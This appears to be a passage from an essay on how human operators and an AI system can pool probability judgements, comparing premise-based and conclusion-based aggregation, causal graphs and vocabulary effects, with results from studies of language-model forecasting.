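Assuming independence by default is risky. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) reports a survey in which 52.1% of people had credit-card debt and 40.6% had a car loan. Multiplying these gives 21.1%, but 28.0% had both. The AI system Jev gave even lower estimates for having both, 16.9% and 16.1%, though it had also underestimated how common each kind of debt was. In the water network, a saboteur who poisoned the main might also jam the valve, so multiplying the two probabilities could understate the danger.

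The same problem arises when a language model supplies the premises. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a system that has a model list the factors behind a decision and then combines them by Bayes' rule. Such factors often depend on each other, so treating them as independent distorts the result. The system therefore adds a network of causal links between them.

One could ask each source how strongly A and B are correlated and average the answers. If ρ is the pooled correlation coefficient, then

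P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B) + ρ · √[P(A) · (1 − P(A)) · P(B) · (1 − P(B))].

This can give an impossible result. Suppose the operators give A and B 0.5 each and are certain that they occur together, so the correlation is 1. The AI gives A 0.9 and B 0.1 and is certain that B occurs only with A, so the correlation is 0.11. The averages are 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.56 for the correlation. The formula then gives "A and B" a probability of 0.33, which is more than the 0.3 for B alone.

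For a continuous quantity, the second step can instead fit a curve. Suppose the pooled probability is 0.5 that the water is at most 10 °C and 0.8 that it is at most 14 °C. Only one normal distribution matches both figures, and it puts the probability of a temperature above 20 °C at about 0.02. This result depends heavily on the choice of a normal curve, since neither source gave a probability specifically for temperatures that high.

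### Agreeing on causes before pooling numbers

Bradley and colleagues propose that the group first decide which variables directly affect which others, and draw these effects as arrows in a graph without loops. The group then pools the probability of each variable given its direct causes, and multiplies the results.

Their example is an aid agency that wants to know the risk of famine. Suppose the experts agree that rainfall affects crop yields, that crop yields affect political conflict, and that crop yields and conflict both affect famine. Then

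P(rainfall, yield, conflict, famine) = P(rainfall) · P(yield given rainfall) · P(conflict given yield) · P(famine given yield and conflict).

The pool preserves every independence that the graph implies. The agency can also give a climatologist more weight on rainfall and a political scientist more weight on conflict. The questions are easier too. If each variable has two values, each expert gives nine probabilities of single events instead of fifteen probabilities of combinations such as "high rainfall, low yield, low conflict and famine".

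The first stage brings the discursive dilemma back, because claims about causes are yes-or-no judgements. Three experts might think:

- yields affect famine, and famine affects conflict;
- famine affects conflict, and conflict affects yields;
- conflict affects yields, and yields affect famine.

Each of the three arrows has majority support, but together they form a loop. Bradley and colleagues prove that with three or more variables, no rule can all at once handle every possible set of loop-free graphs, always return a loop-free graph, treat each arrow separately and without bias for or against it, and avoid dictatorship.

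One solution is to accept an arrow only if more than (m − 1)/m of the experts support it, where m is the number of variables. When the only experts are the operators and the AI, an arrow needs the support of both. The danger is that a missing arrow counts as independence. If the operators think that the chemical could corrode the valve and the AI doesn't, the graph omits the arrow from A to B. The pool then treats A and B as independent, which may hide the link that makes the situation dangerous.

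If both sides accept that causes come before effects and agree on which events come first, their combined arrows can't form a loop. They can then include any arrow that either side believes in. If one side sees no connection between A and B, it can give B the same probability whether or not A happens.

The direction of an arrow can change the result even when nobody's beliefs change. For the two sources whose correlations could not be averaged, an arrow from A to B gives pooled probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.56 for B given A, so the probability of both is 0.39. An arrow from B to A gives 0.3 for B and 1 for A given B, so the probability of both is 0.30. Pennock and Wellman prove more generally that essentially no rule can pool each conditional probability separately and still depend only on the sources' full distributions.

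The question "How probable is B given A?" is also ambiguous for a source that rejects the arrow. Suppose the AI thinks a saboteur may have caused both faults. Finding the chemical in the main would then make a stuck valve more probable, but putting it there would not. Bradley and colleagues distinguish these evidential and causal readings, and add a third in which the source answers as if the group's graph were correct. Whoever collects the numbers must tell both sides which reading to use.

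### How the choice of premises depends on vocabulary

The operators think in terms of A and B. Suppose the AI's basic concepts are A and E, where E means that A and B have the same truth value (both faults are present or neither is). The two vocabularies can express the same things, because E can be defined in terms of A and B, and B can be defined as "A and E have the same truth value".

Suppose one source gives A and B a probability of 0.9 each, the other gives them 0.1 each, and both sources treat A and B as independent. Then both sources give E a probability of 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82.

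| | A | B | E | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Other source | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Pool A and B, then multiply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Pool A and E | 0.5 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.32 to 0.5 |

"A and B" is the same event as "A and E", so in the last row its probability must be at least 0.5 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.32. It can't be 0.25, however A and E are related. The operators and an AI with these concepts would therefore get different answers from the same two sources, even though both pool their premises by plain averaging.

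Dietrich and List acknowledge that logic alone does not pick out the basic events. They suggest counting an event as basic if a suitable language, perhaps an ordinary one, can express it in a sentence not built from others with words such as "and" and "or". This test would favour A and B for the operators, but it helps little with an AI whose internal concepts have no sentences attached. Causes may be a better guide, because a chemical leak and a jammed valve are separate physical faults, and they make E true or false. On that view, one should translate the AI's probabilities into A and B before pooling, even though its network computes A and E.

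The result also depends on whether the group votes on simple or compound premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz consider a conclusion of the form "(A or B) and (C or D)". Suppose one voter accepts only A and C, another accepts only B and D, and a third accepts none of the four. If they vote on the four simple statements, they reject them all, and with them the conclusion. If they vote on "A or B" and on "C or D", they accept both by two to one, and the conclusion follows.

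### Which procedure is more accurate?

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compare the two procedures for yes-or-no votes. In their model, each premise is true with probability q. Each voter judges each premise correctly with probability p, and all the mistakes are independent. Their formulas give these probabilities of a correct decision when the conclusion requires both premises:

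| Voters | p | q | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 101 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Conclusion-based voting does better when voters are few and not very competent and the premises are seldom true, because a voter's mistakes can cancel out. If a candidate is a good teacher but a poor researcher, a voter who gets both wrong still votes correctly against tenure.

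In both of the rows where conclusion-based voting wins, it is right less often than a rule that refuses every candidate, which would be right 75% of the time when q is 0.5 and 96% of the time when q is 0.2. With 101 voters, conclusion-based voting nearly always refuses, because only 36% of voters judge both premises of a worthy candidate correctly. This makes it a poor choice when "no" means leaving a poisoned main open.

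Premise-based voting is always better if the aim is to be right for the right reasons. With three voters who each judge a given premise correctly with probability p = 0.6, the majority is right on both premises 42% of the time, but at least two voters are each right on both premises only 30% of the time.

The model does not carry over directly to probabilities, since a source that gives 0.55 and one that gives 0.95 would both vote "yes". But it does support the point that premise-based pooling benefits when mistakes about one premise are unrelated to mistakes about the other, because different sources can then correct mistakes about different premises.

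Whether a single forecaster does better by breaking a question into parts is a separate issue. For people, it seems to depend on the question. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported in 1994 that splitting a quantity into factors improved estimates when the quantity was extreme and uncertain, but often made other estimates worse.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave language models 100 forecasting questions with many different instructions. They measured how much each instruction changed the Brier score compared with a plain request for a probability. The models' average scores were mostly between 0.21 and 0.23.

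| Instruction | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the event by time | −0.008 | No |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 | No |
| Estimate by multiplying rough factors | +0.008 | No |
| Name two or three related statements, give the odds if each is true, then combine | +0.023 | Yes |

Forecasts also averaged 50% under the last instruction, compared with model averages of 42% to 45% across all the instructions in that part of the study. Asking what would follow if certain statements were true may have made those statements seem more likely. In a simpler analysis, the harm from this instruction was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The models dated from 2024 and did everything in one reply without looking anything up, so the results may not apply well to newer ones.

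Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had more success with a more thorough method. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast each one. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast using all this material. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the more thorough method did better in 94.4% of resamples of the data.

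The gain came from calibration error, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't, and the component of the score that measures this fell from 0.091 to 0.083. The research on the sub-questions was added to the main research and done two days later, so some of the improvement may be due to more and fresher information. Gemini also read the sub-forecasts and then judged the conclusion directly instead of multiplying them, so the method mixes the two procedures.

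The benefit of decomposition also depends on finding the right parts. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked language models to name in advance the factual questions on which their forecasts would disagree. The researchers then generated many forecasts for each of 59 basketball games and 15 other events, and compared the reasoning to find the questions on which the forecasts actually differed. The predicted questions matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle of the two lists would.

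For one game, a model predicted that the forecasts would depend on free throws. One actual disagreement was over whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. The model did better after reading a single forecast, but still missed many of the real disagreements. For the basketball games, nine forecasts typically yielded 28 distinct disagreements, and the number was still growing.

Pooling the premises and pooling the conclusion give the same result whenever two sources agree about one of two independent premises. If an AI lists the premises in advance, it may include only those on which everyone agrees, and the real disagreement then stays hidden in the conclusion. It is safer for the operators and the AI each to write out their reasoning, the AI several times, and to take the premises from the points where these accounts differ.

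### Choosing between the procedures

Pooling the premises suits cases in which each side knows more about a different premise and both agree on how the premises are related. It also records a probability for each premise, which people can challenge. If the pool gives harm a probability of 0.25, an engineer who knows that the valve was replaced last week can object to the 0.5 for B. It is harder to make a specific objection when the record shows only a probability of 0.09 for harm.

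Pooling the conclusion is better when the AI and its operators know that the premises are connected but cannot say how, or when one side is probably right about everything but it is unclear which. It may be the only option when the two sides' concepts do not translate into a shared list of premises. It also makes sense when both sides have a long record of forecasting the conclusion, since that record shows how much weight each deserves.

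When there is time, one can calculate both figures and see whether they lead to the same action. If shutting the main costs 30 instead of 15, leaving it open is better at both 0.09 and 0.25. If the figures lead to different actions, it is worth checking one premise before arguing about procedure. Once someone has tried the valve and both sides know whether it closes, they agree about B, and the two procedures give the same probability of harm.
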